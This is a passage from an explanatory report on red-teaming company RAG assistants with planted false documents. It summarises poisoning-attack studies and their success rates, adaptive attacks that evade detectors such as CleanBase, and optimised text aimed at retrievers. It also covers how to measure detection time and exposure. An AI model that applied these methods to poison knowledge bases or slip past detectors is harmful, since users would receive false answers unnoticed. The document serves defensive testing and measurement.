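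The results also vary between runs. For one model on NQ, ToxicRAG succeeded 88% of the time in the main comparison but 71% in a later test with the same stated settings. That gap is larger than one would expect from drawing a different 100 questions. Lu and colleagues ran each test once and did not ensure that every attack faced the same questions, so ToxicRAG's occasional leads of a few points over its closest rival mean little.

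### Competing true documents

In *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025) tested 13 attacks on five public question sets. They then repeated the attacks on medium and large expansions of each set to measure the effect of adding genuine documents that state the right answer. Seven of the attacks aimed to produce a particular false answer, two of them by planting commands instead of claims. The other six tried to make the system refuse to answer.

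The table shows success rates for PoisonedRAG and for the version of CorruptRAG that held up best, with OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini writing the answers.

| Collection | Attack | Original | Medium expansion | Large expansion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | PoisonedRAG | 62% | 11% | 3% |
| NQ | CorruptRAG | 88% | 50% | 20% |
| HotpotQA | PoisonedRAG | 81% | 20% | 5% |
| HotpotQA | CorruptRAG | 99% | 47% | 12% |
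| MS-MARCO | PoisonedRAG | 81% | 30% | 8% |
| MS-MARCO | CorruptRAG | 96% | 66% | 44% |

Even on the original collections, PoisonedRAG did worse than Zou and colleagues had reported. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the use of a different model, since PaLM 2 is no longer available.

The fall from left to right is much larger. For most questions in the original NQ collection, the retriever returned only one text with the correct answer, which left four places for planted texts. In the expansions, texts with the correct answer took more of those places and gave the model more evidence for it.

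The number of genuine pages on the same subject matters more for a company than the total size of its index. PoisonedRAG was not hindered by twenty million pages on other subjects, but a modest number on the same subject stopped most of its attacks. If a shop mentions its opening year on a dozen pages and its newsletter day on one, a planted document about the newsletter day will probably produce more false answers than an equally convincing one about the opening year. The control team should therefore record in the register how many genuine documents state each true fact, and balance that number across the wiki and the shared drive.

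Operators could also copy important facts onto more pages as a defence. But they would have to update every copy when a fact changes, and a forgotten copy of last year's returns policy can lead the system to give a false answer without any attack.

Retrieving more texts per question helps only if some of the extra texts contain the truth. On the original NQ collection, Zhang and colleagues increased the number of retrieved texts from 5 to as many as 30, and most attacks remained highly effective because the extra texts were mostly irrelevant. Zou and colleagues retrieved 50 texts per question on HotpotQA, about five of them planted, and the attack still succeeded 41% of the time.

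### Other system designs

The benchmark also covered systems that search along several paths, repeat the search while they write, or decide whether to search at all. Texts planted for a simple system often worked on these too, because all of them answer from what they retrieve. The researchers found the same weakness in systems that retrieve images with text, and in agents that look up past solutions before acting.

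One design, FLARE, strongly resisted planted documents because it skips retrieval when the model doesn't seem to need it. A company may gain little from this, because the model can name the capital of France from its training but has to look up which day the staff newsletter comes out.

The success rate also fell in conversations. The test system rewrote each new question using the earlier turns, and the rewritten question matched the planted text less closely. A red team that tests only single questions may therefore overestimate how many false answers a chat assistant gives.

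Zou and colleagues had earlier tested PoisonedRAG against an agent that could search repeatedly before answering. The attack succeeded on 72% of NQ questions, 58% of HotpotQA questions and 52% of MS-MARCO questions, well below its rates against the simple system.

### An attacker with no inside access

*The RAG Paradox* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2025) studies an outside attacker who can only use the system and read the sources it cites. The paradox is that citations meant to earn users' trust also help attackers.

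Choi and colleagues counted an attack as successful when the system retrieved at least one planted text and the answer lacked the correct phrase. The answer did not have to contain the false claim, so refusals counted, as did mistakes the system would have made without the attack. With keyword search and GPT-4o on NQ, 52% of answers lacked the correct phrase before any attack. One older attack in the comparison had a success rate of 47%, even though accuracy barely changed, from 48% before the attack to 49% after it.

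The change in accuracy is a better guide. The researchers' own attack cut accuracy from 48% to 15% in the same test. That is a large effect, but it doesn't show how many users received the planted claim.

They also tried the attack on two public services, ChatGPT and Perplexity. They chose questions that both services answered correctly, so accuracy started at 100% in every row. They then published false documents on outside sites and asked the questions again.

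| Subject | ChatGPT cited a planted text | ChatGPT accuracy afterwards | Perplexity cited a planted text | Perplexity accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented people | 75% | 40% | 100% | 30% |
| Rare species | 25% | 75% | 100% | 30% |
| Everyday questions | 10% | 90% | 50% | 50% |
| Product reviews | 10% | 90% | 70% | 30% |

The last two rows use ten questions each, so one answer changes a figure by 10 percentage points. In five of the eight cases, accuracy fell by exactly the share of answers that cited a planted text. This fits the MS-MARCO result, where most of the resistance came from retrieval.

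ChatGPT did better on familiar subjects, which the researchers attribute to it relying more on what it learned in training. A company's assistant mostly answers questions about private matters, which are more like the invented people than the product reviews.

An authorised red team shouldn't copy the live part of this study, because the researchers put false statements about real products and animals on sites they did not own, where strangers could read them.

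### From laboratory rates to production

Researchers usually write each planted text for a question they already know and then ask that exact question, whereas employees word questions in their own way. Testing with the exact wording inflates the success rate, but only moderately. When Zou and colleagues reworded the questions, PoisonedRAG's success rate fell from 97% to 87% on NQ, from 99% to 93% on HotpotQA and from 91% to 79% on MS-MARCO.

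Knowing what subject users will ask about matters much more. Zou and colleagues asked 1,000 NQ questions that their planted texts did not target. Only 0.3% retrieved a planted text, and none of the answers changed. In production, a document's effect depends first on whether anyone asks about its subject, which a laboratory rate doesn't measure. Before planting a document, the shop can use last month's questions to estimate how often people ask about its subject.

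Access to the retriever made surprisingly little difference. When the simulated attacker could inspect it, the success rate with PaLM 2 stayed at 97% on NQ and fell slightly on the other two collections. Zhang and colleagues found that attackers with this access gained more when the software compared vectors by dot product, which also depends on their lengths, than when it used the cosine. For most exercises, though, an internal red team's knowledge of the company's embedding model probably won't lead it to overstate the threat much.

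A reranker may also block fewer planted documents than an operator hopes, because it usually scores relevance, and a false newsletter page is highly relevant to a question about the newsletter. The closest test in *PoisonedRAG* used two designs that assess retrieved text before relying on it, and the attack still succeeded on 70% to 87% of questions. A reranker that favours approved pages could do better, provided the approval record stays attached when pages are split into chunks.

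Results for newer models are harder to explain. Across the ten models that Zhang and colleagues compared on NQ, PoisonedRAG's success rate ranged from 54% with GPT-4o to 76% with a Gemini model. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet was unusually good at resisting planted commands, but it resisted these planted falsehoods no better than GPT-4o did, with an attack success rate of 56%. All ten models are at least a generation behind those on sale in late 2026, so an operator should measure P(*A* | *C*) again whenever the model changes.

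A better model may detect that two pages disagree, or that a claim contradicts common knowledge. But if the only page in the prompt gives Tuesday as the day the newsletter comes out, the model cannot detect that the correct day is Thursday. The public question sets mostly cover facts that could have been in a model's training data, so the attack success rates measured on them may even be too low for private facts.

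Xu and colleagues warn that headline success rates from separate studies are "not directly rankable" because the set-ups differ in so many ways. They recommend reporting what the attacker knew and could access, how much text the attacker planted, how the target system was configured, and how uncertain the result is. For the shop, that means publishing the counts for each stage next to the final percentage.

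The last factor, P(*U* | *A*), is the least known. Zou, Zhang, Lu and their colleagues measured no further than the system's answer. Choi and colleagues had GPT-4 rate how natural the planted texts sounded, which doesn't measure whether people believed the replies. After the false documents are removed, the shop could ask a sample of the employees who received a false answer whether they believed it, checked it or ignored it. If it can't do that, it should report the chain only as far as the answer and leave out the 0.70.

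## Measuring time to detection

The red team knows when it planted each document, but several events happen between the upload of a false document and its removal. The measured time to detection depends on which two the control team picks as the start and end.

### Where the clock starts and stops

The clock can start at any of four events:

- upload, when the file arrives in a source such as the wiki
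- indexing, when its chunks become searchable
- first retrieval, when a question first brings it up
- first false answer, when the assistant first repeats its claim.

It can stop at any of four others:

- alert, when software flags the document
- recognition, when a person records that the document is false or suspect
- escalation, when that person tells someone who can act on it
- containment, when the document stops reaching answers.

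D-07 is the false page in the shop's register that gives 2009 as the opening year of the second branch. In a hypothetical test, the red team uploads it on a Friday and the synchronisation job indexes it on Monday, which is day 0. The assistant first retrieves it on day 7 and first repeats the wrong year on day 8. A detector flags it on day 10. An employee opens the alert and recognises the error on day 14, tells the wiki's administrator on day 15, and the administrator removes the page on day 18.

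| Clock starts at | Alert | Recognition | Escalation | Containment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upload | 13 days | 17 days | 18 days | 21 days |
| Indexing | 10 days | 14 days | 15 days | 18 days |
| First retrieval | 3 days | 7 days | 8 days | 11 days |
| First false answer | 2 days | 6 days | 7 days | 10 days |

A company that sells detectors could truthfully report 2 days for this document, and an auditor could truthfully report 21.

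For most exercises, the main figure should be the time from indexing to recognition, which is 14 days here. A document can't mislead anyone before the software indexes it, and the software logs exactly when it does so. Later starting points also leave some documents out. If the owner of a page receives a notice of the edit and spots the false year that afternoon, the software may never retrieve the document. A clock that starts at first retrieval would then never start, and the average would omit the best result the shop could hope for.

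The other starting points suit narrower questions. Time from the first false answer measures how quickly the operator reacts once users are receiving false information. Time from upload is suited to testing the checks on new material, because a reviewer may reject a file before it reaches the index.

The end event should be the first written sign that someone has recognised the document as false, such as a ticket or a comment on the page, because the control team can't time the recognition itself. An alert doesn't count, since detectors also flag genuine pages and an alert can go unread, as D-07's did for four days. The ticket or comment must also be about the document. One employee told the help desk that the assistant had the newsletter day wrong, but at that point nobody had recognised that the page behind the answer was false.

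Medical statisticians have the same difficulty with causes of death. *Survival Analysis Part I* (Clark, Bradburn and colleagues, 2003) advises researchers to choose an end event that nobody can misclassify, and so to prefer death from any cause to death from one disease. Containment has that advantage, since the logs show when a document left the index. But an employee who deletes an old folder may remove a false page without noticing it, so the shop should report both containment and recognition.

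Some detection tools can't start until a user or another system doubts an answer. One is RAGForensics, which finds the planted text behind a false answer. *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (2026) presents an alternative, TRACE, which looks for planted answers without being told what they are. In the paper's comparison, TRACE detected more and took less time per question. That time is the computer's running time and excludes the days or weeks that may pass before anyone doubts an answer. An operator who uses a tool like RAGForensics should measure that delay as well.

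### The document and the account

The blue team can discover the false document, the account that uploaded it, or both, and each needs its own detection time. Suppose the security staff notice on day 2 that a new account is uploading pages at midnight, and they disable it. The account's detection time is 2 days, but the false page is still in the index and the assistant still quotes it. If nobody checks what the account uploaded, the page may stay there until its withdrawal date.

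Conversely, a page's owner may correct the wrong year, assume a colleague mistyped it and tell nobody. The document's clock stops, but the account that uploaded it can upload another false page the next day.

Sometimes the security staff will delete everything the account uploaded without reading it, which contains the documents even though nobody has recognised a false claim. The control team should label these removals separately and calculate the results twice, once counting them as detections and once treating them as early withdrawals. The first result describes the whole defence, and the second estimates how long the documents would have lasted if the account had not raised suspicion, as might happen with a false page that the crawler collected from a stranger's website.

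An account created for the exercise is probably easier to spot than a stolen one, because it has no history and colleagues don't recognise the name. A real intruder who has an employee's password may therefore take longer to detect than the exercise suggests.

### Documents that nobody found

Suppose the shop plants 12 documents and observes each for up to 14 days. The blue team finds two on day 1 and one each on days 3, 6 and 10. The control team withdraws two others on day 4, and nobody finds the remaining five.

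The five detected documents took 1, 1, 3, 6 and 10 days, an average of 4.2. That average leaves out the other seven, which went undetected for as long as the team observed them. It can also make detection look faster in a shorter exercise. If the shop had stopped after five days, it would have had only three detections, with an average of 1.7 days, even though no one had worked faster.

Statisticians call the seven observations censored because observation ended before the event. Clark and colleagues list three ways this happens to patients: the study closes, the researchers lose touch with the patient, or a different event makes follow-up impossible. The equivalents for a planted document are that it reaches its withdrawal date, the logs that track it fail, or an employee rewrites the page for an unrelated reason.

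The usual way to include censored observations is the Kaplan–Meier estimator, which medical researchers use for survival after treatment. For each time *tᵢ* at which the blue team detects something, let *dᵢ* be the number of documents it detects, and *nᵢ* the number at risk, meaning those that were still undetected and under observation just before. The estimated share still undetected at time *t* is a product over all the detection times up to *t*:

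S(*t*) = ∏ (1 − *dᵢ* / *nᵢ*)

| Day | At risk | Detected | Withdrawn | Multiply by | Share still undetected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 2 | 0 | 10/12 | 83% |
| 3 | 10 | 1 | 0 | 9/10 | 75% |
| 4 | 9 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 75% |
| 6 | 7 | 1 | 0 | 6/7 | 64% |
| 10 | 6 | 1 | 0 | 5/6 | 54% |
| 14 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 1 | 54% |

The two documents withdrawn on day 4 count as at risk on days 1 and 3, then drop out of the calculation. A simpler method is to divide the seven undetected documents by 12, which gives 58% but wrongly assumes that the blue team had the full 14 days to find each document. Leaving out the two withdrawn documents gives 50% but discards four days of evidence about each.

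The median time to detection is the time at which the curve falls to 50%. Here the curve stops at 54%, so the exercise didn't reach the median. The shop should report the median as more than 14 days rather than guess a number.

Nor can the shop calculate an ordinary mean. *An application of restricted mean survival time in a competing risks setting* explains that researchers can estimate one without extrapolation only if the curve reaches zero during the observation period. They can instead calculate a restricted mean, which counts every time longer than a chosen limit *t*\* as equal to the limit. *Augmenting the logrank test in the design of clinical trials* gives the definition, with *T* as the time to the event:

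μ = E[min(*T*, *t*\*)] = ∫₀^*t*\* S(*t*) d*t*

The integral is the area under the curve. With a limit of 14 days, the shop adds the areas of five rectangles:

(1 × 1) + (2 × 0.833) + (3 × 0.75) + (4 × 0.643) + (4 × 0.536) ≈ 9.6 days

On average, a planted document went undetected for about 9.6 of the first 14 days, more than twice the 4.2-day average from the same exercise. The 9.6-day figure is a restricted mean that depends on the 14-day limit, so the shop can compare it only with another restricted mean over 14 days.

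The shop could estimate the full mean by assuming that the blue team detects documents at a constant rate. The 12 documents spent a total of 99 days under observation, and the blue team detected five of them, or about one every 20 document-days, which implies a mean of 20 days. But the rate doesn't look constant. The blue team found two documents in the first 12 document-days and only three in the next 87. Perhaps someone checks new pages on the day they arrive and rarely looks again. If so, the undetected documents could last much longer than 20 days, and an exercise this short can't show how long.

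With twelve documents, the estimate is also very uncertain. A standard calculation gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 21% to 78% for the share still undetected on day 14.

### When withdrawals distort the curve

The Kaplan–Meier estimator works only if the withdrawn documents were as likely to be found later as those that stayed. *Pitfalls and perils of survival analysis under incorrect assumptions*, which concerns COVID-19 data, calls this assumption independent censoring. A withdrawal date fixed in advance should satisfy it, but a stop condition may not. If the control team withdrew two documents on day 4 because they were about to reach 50 users, it removed the two that readers were most likely to notice, and the 54% estimate is probably too high.

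The shop can check how much this matters by calculating the two extremes. Assuming the blue team would have found both withdrawn documents by day 14, the share still undetected is 5 of 12, or 42%. Assuming it would have found neither, the share is 7 of 12, or 58%. Here the possible error is smaller than the uncertainty from having only 12 documents, but with more withdrawals the error could easily be larger.

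Separate curves for popular and obscure documents can also help, because the assumption then has to hold only within each group. However, each group would need more than six documents to be of much use.

The method makes two other assumptions that can fail in a long exercise. *General Internet service assessment by latency including partial measurements*, which applies the Kaplan–Meier estimator to internet delays, states that the estimator assumes that items starting at different times have the same prospects and that events happen at their recorded times. The first assumption fails if finding one document in the second week makes the blue team more alert to another planted in the third. The second fails if the team reads its alerts only on Mondays, because it will then appear to detect everything on Mondays. The control team should therefore record how often the blue team checks its alerts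 and, without evidence of a more exact time, treat a Monday detection as having happened at some point in the previous week.

### Comparing two groups

Operators often want to know whether the blue team finds fabricated documents faster in one source than another. Clark and colleagues explain the usual method using a lung-cancer trial with 164 patients. Of the patients who had radiotherapy alone, 81% relapsed, compared with 69% of those who also had chemotherapy. These percentages don't account for how long each patient stayed well. The difference is much larger in the Kaplan–Meier median time to relapse, which was 232 days with radiotherapy alone and 402 days with both treatments.

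The log-rank test compares the whole curves. At each relapse, it calculates the number of relapses expected in each group if the treatment made no difference, then adds these up. The radiotherapy group had 70 relapses against an expected 53.4, and the combined group had 54 against an expected 70.6. Dividing the combined group's ratio of observed to expected relapses by the radiotherapy group's ratio gives a hazard ratio of 0.58. At any given time, patients on the combined treatment who were still well had a 42% lower risk of relapse than those in the radiotherapy group.

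The shop could compare its wiki and shared drive in the same way, but it would have far fewer detections than the trial had relapses (124). Suppose the blue team detects 10 of the shop's 24 documents and seems to find those on the wiki at twice the rate of those on the drive. A common approximation gives a 95% interval from about 0.6 to 7 times the drive's rate, so detection on the wiki could be somewhat slower than on the drive or much faster. To tell whether the source matters, the shop would have to combine several exercises or plant many more documents.

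### Exposure

For a single document, exposure is approximately:

exposure = retrievals per day × days until containment × share of retrievals that lead to the false answer

The count of days runs until containment because the assistant can keep repeating a claim after someone has recognised it as false. D-07 had four such days. The last factor is the document's influence on the answer. In the shop's earlier counts, 120 of 300 retrievals led to false answers, so the influence was 0.4.

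| False claim | Retrievals | Days until containment | Influence | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong day for the staff newsletter | 30 a day | 3 | 0.4 | 36 answers |
| Wrong opening year for the second branch | 2 a week | 28 | 0.4 | About 3 answers |

The blue team contained the newsletter page nine times faster, but the page affected about eleven times as many answers. A team that ranked its failures by time to containment would wrongly prioritize the one that affected fewer answers.

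Exposure counts answers without accounting for how much harm each could do. Three false answers about whether a cleaning spray is safe on food could do far more harm than 36 about a newsletter. If the claims differ in seriousness, the control team should report exposure separately for each level of seriousness.

The shop must also calculate exposure for each document separately before adding the results. Popular documents have more readers who might notice a mistake, so they may well have shorter detection times. In the table, the average document has about 15 retrievals a day and lasts 15.5 days. Multiplying these averages together, then by 0.4 and by two documents, gives 188 false answers, while the real total is 39.

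The formula is most useful for planning, when the team estimates how soon a document will reach its limit. Afterwards, the team can count the false answers in the logs, which also accounts for weekends and sudden interest in a subject. The team should subtract from this count the answers that the model would have got wrong without the planted document.

Time to detection can also be measured in retrievals. The newsletter page was retrieved 90 times before the blue team found it and the branch page 8 times, so by this measure the team was slower to find the newsletter page. The Kaplan–Meier estimator works just as well with retrievals in place of days. Days are better for judging routine checks of the wiki, but whether readers notice errors in front of them is better judged in retrievals.

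### What a few planted documents can prove

Suppose the shop plants 10 documents and the blue team finds none within 14 days. The observed detection rate is zero, but the real one could be higher. If the blue team has a probability *p* of finding each document, and the documents are independent, the chance that it misses all 10 is (1 − *p*)¹⁰. The one-sided 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

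*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.26

A team that normally finds up to 26% of false documents within 14 days could plausibly miss all 10. This 26% upper bound falls slowly as the number of documents rises.

| Documents planted, none found | Upper bound on the detection rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |

By the same arithmetic, a blue team that finds all 10 could still have a real detection rate as low as 74%.

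A result of 0 out of 10 therefore shows that the shop can't rely on its blue team to find most false documents. But it doesn't distinguish a team that finds 2% from one that finds 20%, and the shop would need a much larger exercise to confirm that a small improvement had worked.

### Documents found together

These bounds assume that each document is found or missed independently of the others. Documents from the same account often break this assumption, because finding one can expose the rest. Misses can also be linked, as when nobody monitors the shared drive and the blue team misses every document there.

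Suppose the 10 undetected documents came from two accounts, five from each, and that finding any document would have exposed the others from its account. The shop has in effect made only two observations, and the upper bound rises from 26% to 78%. If all 10 came from one account, the bound is 95%, and the shop has learned almost nothing about the detection rate.

Real cases will usually lie between full independence and full dependence. Spreading documents across accounts, topics and dates reduces the dependence but doesn't remove it, because the same few people are looking for all of them, and someone who learns that one page was false will read the next more sceptically.

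Dependence also affects the Kaplan–Meier curve, which multiplies the steps on the assumption that detections are independent. In the shop's 12-document exercise, the two detections on day 1 might have been a single discovery. The control team should record how the blue team found each document, count discoveries as well as documents, and report the time to the first discovery from each account. When it calculates a confidence interval, it should treat documents from the same account as a group, which will usually make the interval wider than 21% to 78%.

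### Estimating the real false documents

While looking for suspicious pages, the blue team may find false documents that the red team did not plant. The share of planted documents it finds can help estimate how many other false documents it missed.

Software engineers developed this method, called error seeding, around 1970. Gerald Weinberg suggested adding known errors to a program to motivate programmers and measure how well they found mistakes. He took the idea from radar stations, where supervisors put artificial aircraft on the screens to keep operators alert and test their performance. Harlan Mills of IBM turned error seeding into a way of estimating the errors left in a program. The American National Bureau of Standards, or NBS, credits Mills's 1972 work with this formula:

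*E* = *I* × *S* / *K*

*E* is the estimated number of real errors, *I* the number of real errors that testers found, *S* the number of planted errors, and *K* the number of planted errors that testers found. Suppose the shop plants 20 false documents, and the blue team finds 12 of them along with 3 false documents that the shop did not plant. Then *E* is 3 × 20 / 12 = 5, so about two more false documents that the shop did not plant are still in the knowledge base.

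The blue team found 60% of the planted documents. If real ones are equally easy to find, the 3 it found are probably about 60% of the total, which would be 5. If the blue team finds only 30% of real ones, there are probably 10.

Research on software suggests that planted faults can be easier to find than real ones. *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs* (2022) tested fuzzers, programs that look for faults by feeding software many unusual inputs. The fuzzers easily found bugs that a tool called LAVA had inserted, but they could not find real bugs that earlier studies had reported, despite using similar resources. Later versions of LAVA made its bugs harder to find, though they still differed significantly from real ones. If planted documents are similarly easy to find, the shop's estimate of 5 is too low.

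Harmless planted documents could instead be harder to find than damaging real ones, because they prompt fewer complaints. If the blue team finds 90% of the real ones, the 3 it found are probably almost all of them. The shop can't tell from the exercise alone which error is larger.

It can reduce the problem by estimating separately for easy and difficult documents. Suppose 10 of the 20 planted claims were implausible, and the blue team found 9 of those and 3 of the 10 plausible ones, which is still 12 of 20 overall. If all 3 real false documents it found made implausible claims, the estimated total is 3 × 10 / 9, or about 3. If they all made plausible claims, it is 3 × 10 / 3, or 10.

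The estimate is also uncertain because the blue team found only 3 real false documents. Even if the team finds exactly 60% of both kinds, a total of anywhere from 3 to 11 real false documents would be reasonably consistent with that result. The shop should use the estimate to decide whether a thorough search is worthwhile, not to tell its directors that two false documents remain.

Mills also worked out a confidence level for cases in which testers find every planted error. If the blue team finds all 20 planted documents and no other false ones, the confidence that no others exist is 20/21, or about 95%. Suppose one other false document did exist and was as easy to find as the planted ones. It would be equally likely to come anywhere in the order of discovery, so its chance of coming last, after all 20 planted ones, would be 1 in 21. This result relies on the same assumption of equal difficulty,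 and it doesn't apply if the blue team found only 12 of the 20.

Most of the false documents that the red team didn't plant are probably outdated pages or honest mistakes, and the shop should correct them as soon as the blue team finds them. Error seeding estimates the total number of unplanted false documents, but it doesn't distinguish mistakes from sabotage.

### Dwell time in ordinary intrusions

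Security companies publish a similar measure called dwell time, which the website Fixed Intel defines as the number of days an attacker is in a victim's systems before detection. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) gives a median of 14 days for the intrusions the security firm investigated in 2025, up from 11 the year before. In 2015 the median was 146 days.

Other companies publish very different figures. Sophos' *Nowhere, man* (2026) reports a median of three days across 661 cases. The median was five days for customers who called in Sophos' incident-response team and two days for customers whose systems Sophos already monitored. Monitored customers made up 69% of the cases, so the overall median depends heavily on how many customers buy each service.

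IBM's latest annual study covers 602 organisations that had suffered a data breach. According to SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026), they took an average of 183 days to identify the breach and another 64 to contain it. These averages are means, so a few very long breaches can pull them far above the median. Some writers quote the combined 247 days as a detection time, but about a quarter of that is containment.

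None of these figures is a good target for planted documents, mainly because dwell time covers only intrusions that somebody eventually discovered. The shop's 4.2-day average likewise left out the seven censored documents. If the shop reported its exercise the way Mandiant reports intrusions, it would report the median for the five detected documents, which was 3 days, although its Kaplan–Meier median was more than 14 days.

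Attackers also reveal many intrusions themselves. In Mandiant's cases, 14% of victims first learned of the attack from the attacker, and another 34% from an outside organisation. In ransomware cases, the share who learned from the attacker was 44%, because attackers have to contact the victim to demand a ransom. Someone who plants a false refund policy on a staff wiki has no reason to announce it, and outsiders may never see the page.

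Intruders usually have to do something that security software can observe, such as running tools or copying data, but a false document can affect a system's answers while sitting unchanged in the index. The closest comparison in Mandiant's data may be with intruders who try to stay unnoticed for a long time. The median time to detection was 122 days both for espionage and for North Korean IT workers who had been hired under false pretences. Even this comparison is loose, because these intruders are still active inside a network.

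The start of an intrusion is also less certain than that of a planted document, whose start time the red team's register records to the minute. Investigators have to work out afterwards when an intrusion began, using whatever evidence remains. Mandiant found that intrusions involving the BRICKSTORM malware lasted 393 days on average, while companies commonly keep logs for only 90.

Even a change in the same company's figure can be hard to interpret. Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, attributes the rise from 11 to 14 days to attackers becoming more sophisticated, particularly at evading defences. Mandiant's report attributes it to the number of espionage and North Korean cases. If the second explanation is right, defenders may have been as quick as before with each type of intrusion. Similarly, if the shop's planted claims were more plausible this year than last, it could wrongly conclude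 from the longer detection times that its staff had become careless.

When an intruder plants a false document, the intruder has a dwell time and the document has a separate time to detection. The dwell time ends when the security team detects the intruder, perhaps after 14 days. The document's time to detection keeps increasing unless someone then checks what the intruder changed in the knowledge base.

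## Automatic detectors and the alert queue

Few companies have the staff to reread a whole knowledge base, but software can do part of that work. Five recent detectors each look for a different sign of planted text, and the sign determines how early each detector can raise an alert.

| Detector | Earliest possible alert | What it looks for | Planted texts per question in the PoisonedRAG test |
|---|---|---|---|
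| CleanBase | After indexing, before any question | Tight groups of similar documents | Five |
| GMTP | When a question retrieves the document | Words that a language model finds improbable | Five |
| RAGSentinel | After retrieval, before the model's answer | Documents that differ from the majority | One, among ten retrieved |
| TRACE | After retrieval, just before the model's answer | The same influential words in several documents | Five |
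| D-SCAN | While the model writes | Attention concentrated on a few documents | Two, among five retrieved |

Each detector's developers tested it on documents from PoisonedRAG, but the number of documents they planted varied (last column). If a team plants one ordinary false page per claim, only RAGSentinel's test resembles its own.

### Searching the stored collection

An attacker who writes five documents for the same question tends to write five similar documents. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanBase*, use this to search a collection before anyone asks it a question. Their software calculates an embedding for every document and links each one to the ten most similar. It then takes a random half of the links, calculates the mean μ and standard deviation σ of their similarity scores, and keeps only the links that score above a threshold:

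τ = μ + 2.5σ

Finally, CleanBase flags every document that belongs to a clique, a group of at least three documents that all have links to one another. Without the threshold, it flagged 99.5% of the genuine documents in the NQ collection.

Jin and colleagues tested CleanBase against nine attacks on six public collections, the largest of which had 5.4 million documents. On average, CleanBase flagged 1.9% of genuine documents. It missed 6% of the PoisonedRAG documents written without access to the retriever and 34% of those written with it. Deleting everything CleanBase flagged reduced PoisonedRAG's success rate on HotpotQA from 97% to 6%.

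On NQ, CleanBase found 452 of the 500 planted documents. Its false positive rate was only 1.8%, but that amounted to about 48,000 genuine documents. Someone checking the flagged documents by hand would read more than 100 for each planted one.

Jin and colleagues propose deleting the flagged documents instead, because large collections usually repeat the same facts elsewhere. This worked well for ordinary questions. The system retrieved a correct source for 81.0% of HotpotQA questions before the deletions and 80.2% afterwards. They also wrote questions about genuine documents that at least one of three detectors, including CleanBase, had wrongly flagged. For these questions, the system retrieved the right source 94% of the time before CleanBase's deletions and 85% afterwards. Another of the detectors flagged far more genuine documents than CleanBase did, so CleanBase had probably not flagged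 most of the documents in this sample. The loss must be larger for the genuine documents that it did flag.

Automatic deletion is riskier for a company's documents than for these collections. Staff write product pages from a template and keep last year's policy next to this year's, so the company's only page on a subject may look much like its other pages, and CleanBase could easily flag it.

Jin and colleagues acknowledge that CleanBase can't flag a group of one or two documents, because a clique needs three. It will miss a single false page about the newsletter. If the red team plants three versions of a claim on different days, the control team should note when the third entered the index, since CleanBase can't flag the group before then. Jin and colleagues add that their method offers no provable security. Against documents adapted to the detector, the average miss rate rose to 20% when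 the simulated attacker didn't know the detector's settings and 96% when the attacker did, although these documents also produced fewer false answers. On NQ, switching to one alternative embedding model raised the miss rate for PoisonedRAG from 10% to 93%.

The method's main advantage is speed. It checked 57,638 financial documents in one minute, so an operator could run it every night. DataSentinel, which checks each document separately for hidden commands, needed more than ten hours. It also missed 98% of the PoisonedRAG documents, which make false claims instead of giving commands.

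### Checking documents as questions retrieve them

Some attackers use an optimisation program to add words that make a document match a question more closely, and the result often reads like gibberish. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Safeguarding RAG Pipelines with GMTP*, use gradient-based masked token probability (GMTP) to look for these words in retrieved documents.

For each document, GMTP calculates how much each token affects the similarity score and selects up to ten of the most influential. It hides them one at a time and has BERT, a small language model that fills gaps in text, estimate the probability of the original token. The document's score is the average of the five lowest probabilities. If that score is below a tenth of the average for 1,000 documents known to be relevant, GMTP replaces the document with the next-best match.

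In tests with 200 questions from each of three collections, GMTP removed 97% to 100% of the planted documents that the two main retrievers returned, along with about 2% to 5% of genuine documents. With ten documents per question and a 4% false positive rate, the chance of at least one false alarm per question is 1 − 0.96¹⁰, or about one in three, if the errors are independent. With one retriever and no attack, removing genuine documents lowered accuracy from 64% to 60% on NQ and from 71% to 60% on MS MARCO.

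Kim and colleagues warn that GMTP may miss naturally written false information, which they did not test. When they reduced the optimised text in PoisonedRAG documents to a minimum, GMTP removed only 50% to 70% of those retrieved. The shop's false newsletter page has no optimised text. In the sentence "the newsletter comes out on Tuesdays", BERT would probably assign Tuesdays about the same probability as Thursdays. GMTP might be more likely to flag a genuine page full of part numbers than the false page.

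*RAGSentinel* (Quan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) compares the retrieved documents with each other. It uses a separate encoder, a model that turns text into vectors and never writes an answer. The encoder reads the question alone to produce a vector *h*₀, then reads the question with each document to produce *hᵢ*. The difference *hᵢ* − *h*₀ represents what that document adds. RAGSentinel limits unusually large differences, then subtracts the average difference because all the documents share a topic. Finally, it finds the geometric median of the results, the point with the smallest total distance to them. A few outliers cannot move this point far.

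RAGSentinel scores each document by combining its distance from the median with its distance from its nearest neighbours. It treats a document as planted if the score exceeds a limit that it recalculates for every question. It then passes at most half of the retrieved documents to the model.

With one planted document among ten, attacks succeeded at most 11% of the time against RAGSentinel, compared with 24% to 65% without a defence. The tests covered three attacks, three question sets and three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. When there was no attack, RAGSentinel's effect on accuracy ranged from no change (82% for one model on MS MARCO) to a drop from 76% to 61% (for another model on HotpotQA).

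Quan and colleagues prove that RAGSentinel removes every planted document if planted documents are a minority of those retrieved and the encoder places them far enough from the genuine ones. They do not claim that every false document meets the second condition, and they also assume that the attacker has no access to the encoder. When four or more of the ten documents were planted, false answers outnumbered correct ones.

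Relying on majority agreement is risky when facts change. Suppose the shop extends its returns period from 30 to 60 days and updates one page, while several older pages still give 30. The only correct page is now the outlier, and RAGSentinel might remove it.

GMTP and RAGSentinel are filters. They can keep a false page out of every prompt while it stays in the index and nobody learns that it exists. Users are safe as long as the filter works, but the time to recognition keeps increasing. The operator has to turn removals into alerts. With RAGSentinel, only the removal of documents over the limit should trigger an alert, because it also drops acceptable documents to keep the prompt short.

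### Watching the model that answers

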